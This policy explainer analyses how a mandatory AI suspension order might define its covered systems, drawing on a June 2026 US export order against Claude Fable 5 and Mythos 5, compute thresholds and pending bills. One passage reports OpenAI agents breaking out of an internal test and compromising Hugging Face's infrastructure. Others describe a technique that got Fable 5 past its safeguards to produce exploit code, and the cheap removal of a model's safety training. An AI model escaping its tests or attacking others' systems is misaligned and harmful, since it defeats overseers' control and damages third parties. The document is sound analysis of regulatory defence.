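# Defining which AI systems a mandatory suspension order covers

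## What a suspension order does and how to judge its definition

A suspension order is a binding government instruction to temporarily stop training, releasing, using or giving access to specified AI systems. Aviation authorities have a comparable power to ground a type of aircraft. Every suspension order needs a covered class, the set of models or systems it applies to. How the government defines this class determines who must comply. It can name models individually, or it can describe them by the computing power used to train them, what they can do in tests, their descent from another model, their use, or the company that made them.

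Few laws provide for orders of this kind. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. The US order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all customers, was an export-control measure. Congress has still not enacted a statute for stopping AI systems. Two House bills from July 2026 would do so, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in committee, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

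### Models, weights and systems

A model is a trained program. It consists of an architecture, which is the layout of its calculations, and weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model's weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model.

A system is a product built around one or more models, with an interface, tools and safeguards. Safeguards are the filters, refusals and access limits that a developer adds to reduce misuse. Some are trained into the model's weights, so that it refuses certain requests. Others are separate programs that screen incoming requests, and a developer can change those without changing the weights. Perez describes Fable 5 as the same model as Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry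 to a weaker model. So "this model" and "this product" can refer to different things even when a company sells both under one brand.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, and counts both the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer.

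Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, usually with far less compute than the original run. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It can require little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by state-of-the-art ones. Distillation also doesn't require the original model's weights, so it can spread abilities from models whose developers keep the weights secret.

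### What an order can suspend

An order against training stops a computation in a data centre before the model is finished. The model has no customers yet, and its name may be an internal code word. Testers can examine intermediate copies, but nobody can yet measure what the finished model will be able to do. An official can, however, ask who is running the computation and how much compute the developer plans to use. Definitions by compute or by developer therefore suit an order against training much better than a definition by measured ability.

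By the time of release, the developer has a finished model that outside evaluators can test. No customer depends on it yet, so a mistaken order does less damage than it would a month later.

An order that covers only release leaves the developer free to use the model internally, which can also do harm. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) broke out of an internal test, and about 700 of them, as Perez recounts, compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of this involved a customer. The FRONTIER Act addresses the problem by listing development, deployment and internal use separately. The separate listing is necessary because the Act's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it.

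When the developer hosts the model, running it on machines it controls and answering requests over the internet, customer access is the easiest thing to stop because the developer can turn it off centrally. It is harder to deal with what other firms have built on the model, and to apply orders that bar only some users, because who is covered then depends on facts about people that the developer may not know. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites legal commentators who regarded the June order as the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model; earlier controls had dealt with shipments of chips or transfers of weights.

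Possession of weights is the hardest activity to suspend. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that weights, unlike scarce advanced chips, are software, and people can copy and distribute them at will. Once a developer has published weights, it cannot disable other people's copies. An order would have to bind every holder and let each one work out whether a particular file is covered. The file's name is not reliable evidence, and even a digital fingerprint computed from the file changes when somebody alters a single weight.

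This is why one definition can succeed for one purpose and fail for another. "Model A" is a perfectly good description in an order about hosted access, because the developer knows which machines serve Model A. In an order about possession the same two words leave thousands of strangers guessing about altered copies. (Suspending possession also need not mean destroying anything. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights.)

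### How an order differs from a statute

A legislature that defines a class of AI systems can take its time, but it still faces what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls an evidence dilemma, in which an early response may entrench ineffective policies and a late one may leave society exposed. A statute can soften the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence first, which is how the paper interprets California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53. An official who believes that a model is dangerous tonight cannot wait for those disclosures.

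Under the FRONTIER Act, a change to the compute threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, but an emergency order would bind the developer as soon as it was served, if necessary before the Secretary of Commerce had made a full finding of danger. The June order was faster than most statutes would allow. Perez cites a press report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Three days later, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts still unclear.

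Engineers and company lawyers have to apply the definition on the first evening, using records they already have, such as server lists, customer accounts and training logs. If the definition depends on the result of a three-week test campaign, they cannot know whether their systems are covered, and the cautious ones will switch off more than they need to. The drafter also has incomplete evidence, perhaps a single demonstration on a single model. A narrow definition therefore risks leaving equally dangerous systems running, while a broad one stops harmless systems at once, with no comment period in which a hospital, for example, could warn that it would lose a tool it relies on.

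### The tests of a good definition

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derived six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and good legislative practice. He had ordinary regulation in mind, but the requirements also apply to suspension orders, where some matter more and others less.

Given a rule's objective, a definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. A definition that fits an order about biological weapons may be far too wide for one about election fraud. If the government does not state its objective, outsiders cannot judge whether the definition fits.

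Schuett also requires a definition to be precise and understandable. For a suspension order, this means a firm must be able to tell whether it is covered. In the United States, these requirements rest partly on the vagueness doctrine, under which a statute violates due process if ordinary people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Secret criteria can also leave firms guessing. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that the US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a "covered frontier model" designation that depends on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. That scheme is voluntary. Under a binding order, a developer that could not see the benchmark would have to wait for an official to say whether it was covered. That might be tolerable if the official notified each firm individually, but a secret benchmark would be useless as a general rule.

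In Schuett's sense, a definition is practicable if someone can decide a concrete case with little effort from information typically available to them. In a suspension order, this depends very much on who decides. A developer can read its training compute from its own logs, while an official usually has to rely on what the developer reports. If the order covers a product on public sale under a known name, the official can identify it without help. It makes sense to ask separately whether an official can check the definition, because a rule that firms can apply but nobody can verify depends entirely on the firms' honesty.

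His last requirement is flexibility, meaning that a definition should accommodate technical progress and avoid elements likely to change soon. This matters less for an order than for a statute, since orders don't last as long. Provisional orders under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days at most. Flexibility still matters somewhat, because a developer can release a new version of a model within that time.

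Schuett has no separate requirement for resistance to evasion, but a suspension order needs one because the firms it covers have an immediate financial reason to escape it. The government should respond differently depending on how they do so. Suppose an order covers every model above a certain amount of training compute, and its purpose is to stop models that can write working attacks on software. If a developer removes that ability and submits the test results, the order has achieved its purpose and the definition should release the model. If another developer trains its next model just below the threshold and keeps the ability, that is lawful redesign. Punishing the firm would be wrong, because it has hidden nothing and the fault is in the definition, which the government has to redraft. If a third developer sells the suspended model under a new label and tells the regulator it is unrelated,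 or leaves part of the training run out of its records, that is concealment. Inspection and penalties might prevent concealment, but better wording will not.

So a drafter has to estimate how easily a firm could get a dangerous model outside the order's definition, and how likely an inspector is to catch a firm that lies about its model. The two estimates can differ widely for the same definition.

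No definition does well on every criterion. Schuett scored definitions based on technical approach, application and capability. He rated all of them precise, but none passed both inclusion tests. He recommended combining elements of the three types.

### Seven test cases

It helps to try each kind of definition on the same imaginary examples. Model A is a large language model whose developer hosts it and sells access. Testers have found that it can discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them without expert help, so the government wants to suspend it. The other six examples are products related to Model A in some way.

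| Test case | Description | Should an order aimed at A's danger cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | The model whose ability prompted the order | Yes |
| The renamed twin | The same weights, sold under another name with different safeguards | Yes, with a possible exception for proven safeguards |
| The hospital model | A version of A that a hospital has fine-tuned for its own work | Disputable |
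| The student model | A small model trained on A's answers | Only if it has acquired the ability |
| The rival model | Another developer's equally able model, trained with a tenth of the compute | Yes, once the government has evidence of equal ability |
| The video generator | A model trained with as much compute as A, without the dangerous ability | No |
| The transcription app | An app that sends requests to A | Its connection to A, perhaps; the app itself, no |

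The renamed twin has the dangerous ability because it has the same weights. Whether its safeguards justify an exception depends on what the order suspends. If the order concerns access, continued access may be acceptable when customers can reach the twin only through filters shown to block the attacks. If the order concerns possession, the filters don't matter, because whoever holds the weights can run them without filters.

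The hospital model is a harder case. The hospital means no harm, but its intentions are little evidence of what the model will do when someone asks it for an attack. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects relevant experiments. In one, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. In another, researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model with public weights, for under $200 of compute. On the other hand, the hospital model's users are known staff working through a narrow interface, and patients may suffer if the tool is shut off overnight. Reasonable officials could decide either way, and they might decide differently for a copy on the hospital's own servers than for one that A's developer hosts and can monitor.

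It is hard to know which of A's skills a student model has learned. A small model trained on A's answers to tax questions has probably picked up little skill at attacking software, but one trained on A's code might have picked up a good deal. A definition that includes every model trained on A's outputs would cover both despite this difference, while one that includes no such models would let someone distil A's dangerous skills into a model outside the order.

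The rival model poses the same danger as A, and if the order leaves it out, A's customers may switch to it. Anthropic made a related complaint in June, that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the government had seen Fable 5 do. But evidence about A is not evidence about the rival, and the rival's developer could fairly ask for tests of its own model before losing its business. Whether the order should cover the rival also depends on whether the government was really worried about a hole in A's safeguards, which the rival's safeguards may not have.

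The order should not cover the video generator, whatever one thinks the danger is. The generator is on the list because it shares one conspicuous feature with A that the rival model lacks, the size of its training run.

The transcription app contains no dangerous model. If A is shut down, the app's requests will fail whether or not the order mentions the app, and its maker can look for another supplier. Whether A's developer may keep serving the app is debatable. People who can only upload recordings have few ways to ask for a software attack, so an exception would add little risk. But a recording can contain spoken instructions, and if the app passes them to A unfiltered, people could use the app to regain access to A.

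## Naming the models: the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The simplest way to define which AI systems an order covers is to name them. The US Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when it forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Commerce changed the order once and withdrew it after 18 days.

### The letter of 12 June

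Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, it received an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one firm that a specified export now needs a licence. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department keeps these letters confidential, but Bloomberg published this one four days after Anthropic received it.

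In a letter quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the operative sentence, which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as any company or other body incorporated abroad.

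The order covered an equally broad range of acts. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States, including Anthropic staff. The requirement would last until Lutnick revised or rescinded it in another letter, and a breach carried criminal and civil penalties.

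Neither the phrase that identifies the models nor the operative sentence mentions versions, successors or derivatives. The operative sentence also omits the number 5, which creates a small ambiguity. When Amazon's cloud business announced Fable 5, it mentioned that a few customers already had an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview (AWS, 2026). Read literally, "the Mythos models" could include it. The more natural reading is that Lutnick was abbreviating the two full names. Anthropic evidently read it that way, because it announced that access to all its other models would continue.

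### Why Anthropic switched both models off for everyone

The order did not stop Anthropic from serving American citizens, but it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French engineer in Chicago also counted as a foreign person. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all users that evening.

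Anthropic said it was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The order covered too much in practice because Lutnick defined the people it applied to too broadly, though his definition of the models was about as narrow as possible.

Anthropic's other models stayed available because the order named only Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable public model, was not named, so engineers did not have to test it or argue about whether it was dangerous, and customers could move their work to it the same night.

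Customers still had to find out whether their systems used either model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advised them to check model names, aliases (labels in a customer's software that stand for a model), routing rules and fallback settings. Some integrations automatically adopt the newest model, so a company could have been sending requests to Fable 5 without anyone there having chosen it.

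The guide also warned customers not to assume that only products with "Mythos" in the name were affected, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic had put Fable 5, the more heavily filtered version, on general sale and given Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

This made the choice of names important. Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. If Lutnick had named only Fable 5, Anthropic could have kept giving foreign partners Mythos 5, which lacked many of those safeguards. He avoided this gap by listing both, which he could do because Anthropic had publicly announced that they were the same model. If the company had also been selling those weights to a few clients under an unpublicised third name, the list would not have covered that product.

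### How the government lifted the order

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of organisations at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* pointed out.

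Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. This makes sense if the government was now relying on control over who the users were, since a hundred vetted institutions may be a smaller risk with a lightly filtered model than the general public with a heavily filtered one. But treating the two names separately had an odd result inside Anthropic, where the wording of the second letter let a foreign employee work freely with Mythos 5 but still required a licence for Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards.

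Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, again referring to "the Mythos or Fable models", and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had committed in exchange to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for current and future releases. This last commitment covered successor models, which the licence requirement had never mentioned. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane complains that the letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

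The technical change in those 18 days was to the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter and reports that, in over 99% of cases, the filter blocks the technique that had caused the alarm, but that it also refuses more harmless coding requests. The Fable 5 that customers got back in July was therefore somewhat different from the one they had lost in June, under the same name. Because the order defined the covered models by name, improving the filter could not take Fable 5 out of the covered class, and it stayed there until Lutnick removed it.

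### The dispute over why these two

Anthropic objected from the first evening that the government had singled out its models for something other models could do as well. Amazon researchers had found a technique that got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

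Anthropic later repeated the exercise on other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large financial stake in the results, but it had outside support from more than 80 security executives and experts, who signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the controls. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the signatories did not dispute that Mythos-class models could find flaws and write working exploits, but argued that other models could too.

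In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked what "principled distinctions, if any" the department was drawing among advanced models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the capability was unique to one developer, whether unrestricted models, including ones with public weights, had it, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

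The government's account is more substantial than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or deploy the models, according to Freifeld, a Reuters reporter who saw the letter. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed officials had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model and the company had refused. However, Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said nobody had previously told the company of a national security threat. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports his explanation that it was based on the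 government's own evaluation of the risks. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of Commerce, carries out such assessments.

Semafor reported a separate concern that Anthropic had released Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. If this was a major reason for the order, a comparison with GPT-5.5 is irrelevant, because the concern was about Anthropic's choice of partners.

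A fair technical argument also supports naming only these two models. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Fable 5 is the same model with filters, so a hole in those filters might do more harm than a hole in a weaker rival's. Anthropic replies that the Amazon technique never reached any ability unique to Mythos, and on the published evidence this seems right. But an official who has seen the filters fail once may reasonably doubt that they will hold against a foreign intelligence service. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents the government's best case as stopping access first and settling the technical merits afterwards.

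Some facts don't fit this account well. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities. It had also blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after a quarrel over military uses of its models.

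Lutnick named the models in June without giving his reasons, so outsiders could not tell from the order whether he had made a technical judgement or acted on a grudge. Any order that lists models by name can leave this doubt, because the official doesn't have to disclose why he chose them. If he instead defines a class by compute or measured ability, he has to reveal at least what he is measuring, and firms can check whether he has applied the criterion evenly.

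### Whether access to a model is an export

Export law has long covered intangible technology as well as goods. It also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. It is hard to say whether letting someone use Fable 5 counts as a "release", because the user receives answers but never sees the weights.

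Harvard Law Review's essay argues that calling this a release is a considerable stretch, since a 2016 Commerce rule explained that potential access to technology does not by itself reveal it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the export-control bureau treated remote use of cloud software as not an export. Congress seems to have shared that view, since in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which there would have been little need to do if they already applied.

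The government would most likely answer that distillation makes access to a model nearly as good as possession, and Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers distil its models. The essay replies that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers execute, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The rule has therefore not been triggered before just because someone could extract the controlled material with enough work.

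Rozenshtein suggested that the dangerous answers themselves could instead count as controlled technology, because somebody could use them to build attack tools. But Lutnick's letter imposed the requirement on the models, and did not specify which answers were controlled or which controlled items they might help to build. He also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in specified countries, but applied the restriction to every foreign person worldwide. Mayer Brown calls that unprecedented. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Fable 5 with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

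This legal argument depends on what a model's name refers to. If "Claude Fable 5" meant the weights, the order fitted export law fairly well, but it would have applied mainly to foreign employees who handled the weights and hardly affected ordinary customers. If the name meant the running service, the order applied to everyone and its legal basis was doubtful. Anthropic followed the wider reading, as almost any company facing possible criminal penalties would. A drafter who names a model should state whether the order concerns its weights, access to it, or both.

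### What happened when gun makers changed the names

Naming fails most obviously when the maker changes the name. The best-known American example is the federal assault weapons ban, in force from 1994 to 2004. Congress listed nine groups of firearms by make and model, such as the Colt AR-15 rifle and the Intratec TEC-9 pistol, and included "copies or duplicates" of them in any calibre. To catch guns not on the list, it also banned any semi-automatic rifle that took a detachable magazine and had at least two of five features, such as a folding stock, a bayonet mount or a flash suppressor. It set similar tests for pistols and shotguns.

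Manufacturers soon sold altered guns under new names. Colt sold a version of the AR-15 as the Match Target. Intratec removed the threaded barrel from its pistol and renamed it the AB-10, which buyers understood to stand for "after ban". Christopher Koper, a criminologist who evaluated the law for the Justice Department's research arm, found in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004) that fairly cosmetic changes, such as removing a flash hider or bayonet mount, were enough to turn a banned weapon into a legal substitute. The substitutes still fired one round per trigger pull and took detachable magazines.

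The words "copies or duplicates" did little to prevent this, because federal authorities concentrated on exact copies. A firm could not sell an identical AR-15 under a new name, but it could openly and legally sell one with a few parts removed, using the features test to determine which ones.

The same words can cover more guns under a broader reading. Massachusetts had copied the federal definition into state law and kept it after the federal ban expired. In 2016 its attorney general, Maura Healey, announced that a gun was a copy or duplicate if its internal working parts were substantially similar to those of a listed gun, or if its receiver, the frame that houses the firing mechanism, was interchangeable with a listed gun's. That covered most of the altered AR-15s. Dealers in the state had understood the definition differently and sold these guns openly for years, and they learned of the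 new reading from a notice.

A drafter who extends a list too broadly also risks having a court strike it down. Columbus, Ohio, banned 46 guns by name, along with other models from the same manufacturer that had the same action design and "slight modifications or enhancements". A federal appeals court struck down the ordinance in 1994, holding that an ordinary buyer could not be expected to know how one gun had developed from another. The judges also objected that the city had banned certain brands while leaving equally capable guns from other makers on sale.

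A language model's weights are its closest equivalent to a gun's receiver. An order could cover "Model A, and any system that runs the same weights, under any name". This would prevent evasion by relabelling, as the exact-copy reading did for guns. Slightly altered weights would fall outside the order, and how far it should extend to them is a question about derivatives.

Naming models differs from naming guns in ways that both hurt and help the regulator. An inspector with a catalogue can look at a rifle, but a customer of a hosted model sees only a label and some answers, and the developer can point that label at different weights without telling anybody. Relabelling also takes minutes, while a gun maker has to retool. But the Columbus problem mostly disappears when an order binds a single developer. A gun buyer may not know which design came from which, whereas a developer has training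 records that show this for its models. Wording too vague for the public could therefore be clear to the one firm that receives the letter.

### Naming and the test cases

Model A is the easy case because its developer knows which machines serve it. An official can open the product the next morning and check whether it still responds.

The renamed twin has the same weights as the listed model but different safeguards, which is close to how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were related. A bare list covers the twin only if the official knows it exists, while the same-weights clause covers it either way. Under a bare list, a firm that kept selling the twin could plausibly argue that the order did not mention it. Under the clause, the firm would have to lie about which weights the twin runs, and the government can treat that as concealment. Neither wording settles whether the twin's safeguards justify an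 exception. Lutnick dealt with that by writing a second letter, which was workable for two products but would be much less so for forty.

An order that names models does not cover the rival model until the government has evidence about it and writes another letter. A legislature could not easily run a permanent regime this way, because the orders would always lag behind the newest release.

In June the government got at least one of Anthropic's rivals to limit a release without an order naming the company. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, after a request from officials. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass the voluntary process for sharing models before release. The letter to Anthropic thus put pressure on developers it did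 not bind. No definition limited which models that pressure applied to, so a developer deciding whether to hold back a new model had only the example of Fable 5 to go by.

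## Covering models by training compute

A definition by training compute gives developers a number they can compare with their own records, and the government doesn't have to know a model's name. If the June restrictions had applied to every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI could have worked out for itself whether they covered GPT-5.6. The drawback is that compute measures the effort that went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

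### Calculating training compute

Developers usually estimate a language model's training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters here are the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

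A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and well below one of 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B, a real model of similar size with public weights, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens and reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An official who put the full 671 billion into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above a 10^25 threshold.

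The other way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by the running time and the speed they achieve. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run, so 16,000 of them would take about 65 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model. An inspector can calculate both estimates and ask the developer to explain any large difference.

### Where legislators have drawn the line

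| Law or bill | Line | What follows from crossing it | How the line can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | A presumption of systemic risk, with testing and security duties | The European Commission can amend it |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Duties to publish safety information and report incidents | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
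| Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (defunct) | More than 10^26, plus a test of purpose | Testing, and possibly a review that can end in a ban on deployment | Congress, after advice at least every two years |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | More than 10^26 | A federal testing programme | The Energy Secretary, with Congress's approval |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 | At least 10^25 | A pause, then a federal charter | The proposed AI secretary, every year |

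The details of the 2024 bill come from AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), and the compute threshold in the 2025 bill comes from the text published by the U.S. Congress. Congress Docket, an unofficial summary, describes how the Energy Secretary could change that threshold.

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. This works tolerably well for a rule about paperwork and testing, but under a suspension order the developer would lose its customers while it waited for a decision.

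SB 53's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. (In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and a scoring program rewards the good ones.) Otherwise, a developer could stop the original run at 9 × 10^25 operations, call the model finished, and leave the remaining training out of the total. The EU Act's recitals also include the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by other models.

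### The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced this bill as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines by ability, and pause work on "advanced" AI systems. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House bill generally defines these as systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the definition by training in whole-number arithmetic.

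During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The length of the pause would therefore depend on how quickly the government hired staff and wrote rules, and developers could do nothing to shorten it. "Fully staffed" is also a loose condition, since most government departments always have some vacancies.

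Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* quotes his promise that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". The pause partly fits that promise, because models already on sale could stay on sale, but developers could not modify them. Suppose a developer discovered a flaw in a released model's safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Retraining the model to refuse the dangerous requests would be a modification, and adding a separate filter might be one too, because the bill regulates systems. Without an exception for security fixes, the developer could only leave the flaw in place or withdraw the product.

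The ban on fine-tuning also has odd results. Under the compute definition alone, a hospital would break the pause by fine-tuning its own copy of Llama 3.1 405B but not by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 is newer and did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek published.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the pause as covering the most advanced AI systems. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers far more than that. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. A sponsor who wants to slow the whole industry may be happy with the lower threshold, but someone who heard only "most advanced" would probably expect it to be at least ten times higher.

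### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the fullest defence of such thresholds. Language models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Compute is also much easier to measure than danger. A developer can calculate it before training begins, from the number of parameters and training tokens it plans to use.

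Heim and Koessler also argue that large amounts of compute are hard to hide. At the H100 speed above, 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts. The chip seller, the cloud provider and the electricity company would all have records. At $2 per chip-hour, the computation would cost about $140 million, so a threshold at that level also excludes nearly all small firms and universities.

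Both advantages shrink when the threshold is lower. A run of 10^25 operations needs 2,900 chips for the same 100 days and costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. It is also much less conspicuous to a cloud provider. The defunct 2024 bill would have made data centres report to the government if they could perform 10^20 operations a second and were used to train covered models. Such a centre, at full speed, reaches 10^26 operations in about 12 days. A centre a tenth of that size would not have had to report, but could reach 10^25 in the same time. Officials enforcing the Sanders and Casar pause would need a register that includes considerably smaller sites.

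Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but advise against using it alone to decide what a developer must do about the risk. A developer wrongly flagged by a filter has to do some extra testing and paperwork, while one wrongly covered by a suspension order could lose its business. Their argument therefore supports using a compute threshold to decide whom to investigate much more strongly than it supports a pause that begins as soon as a model crosses the threshold.

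### How efficiency gains erode a fixed line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better architectures, better data and better training methods. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a developer needs only the original amount divided by r^t. For an ability that takes 10^26 operations today:

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
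|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

In two years, at the slower rate, developers will need slightly more compute than the EU line to build today's 10^26 model. At the faster rate, they will need less than a third of the EU line.

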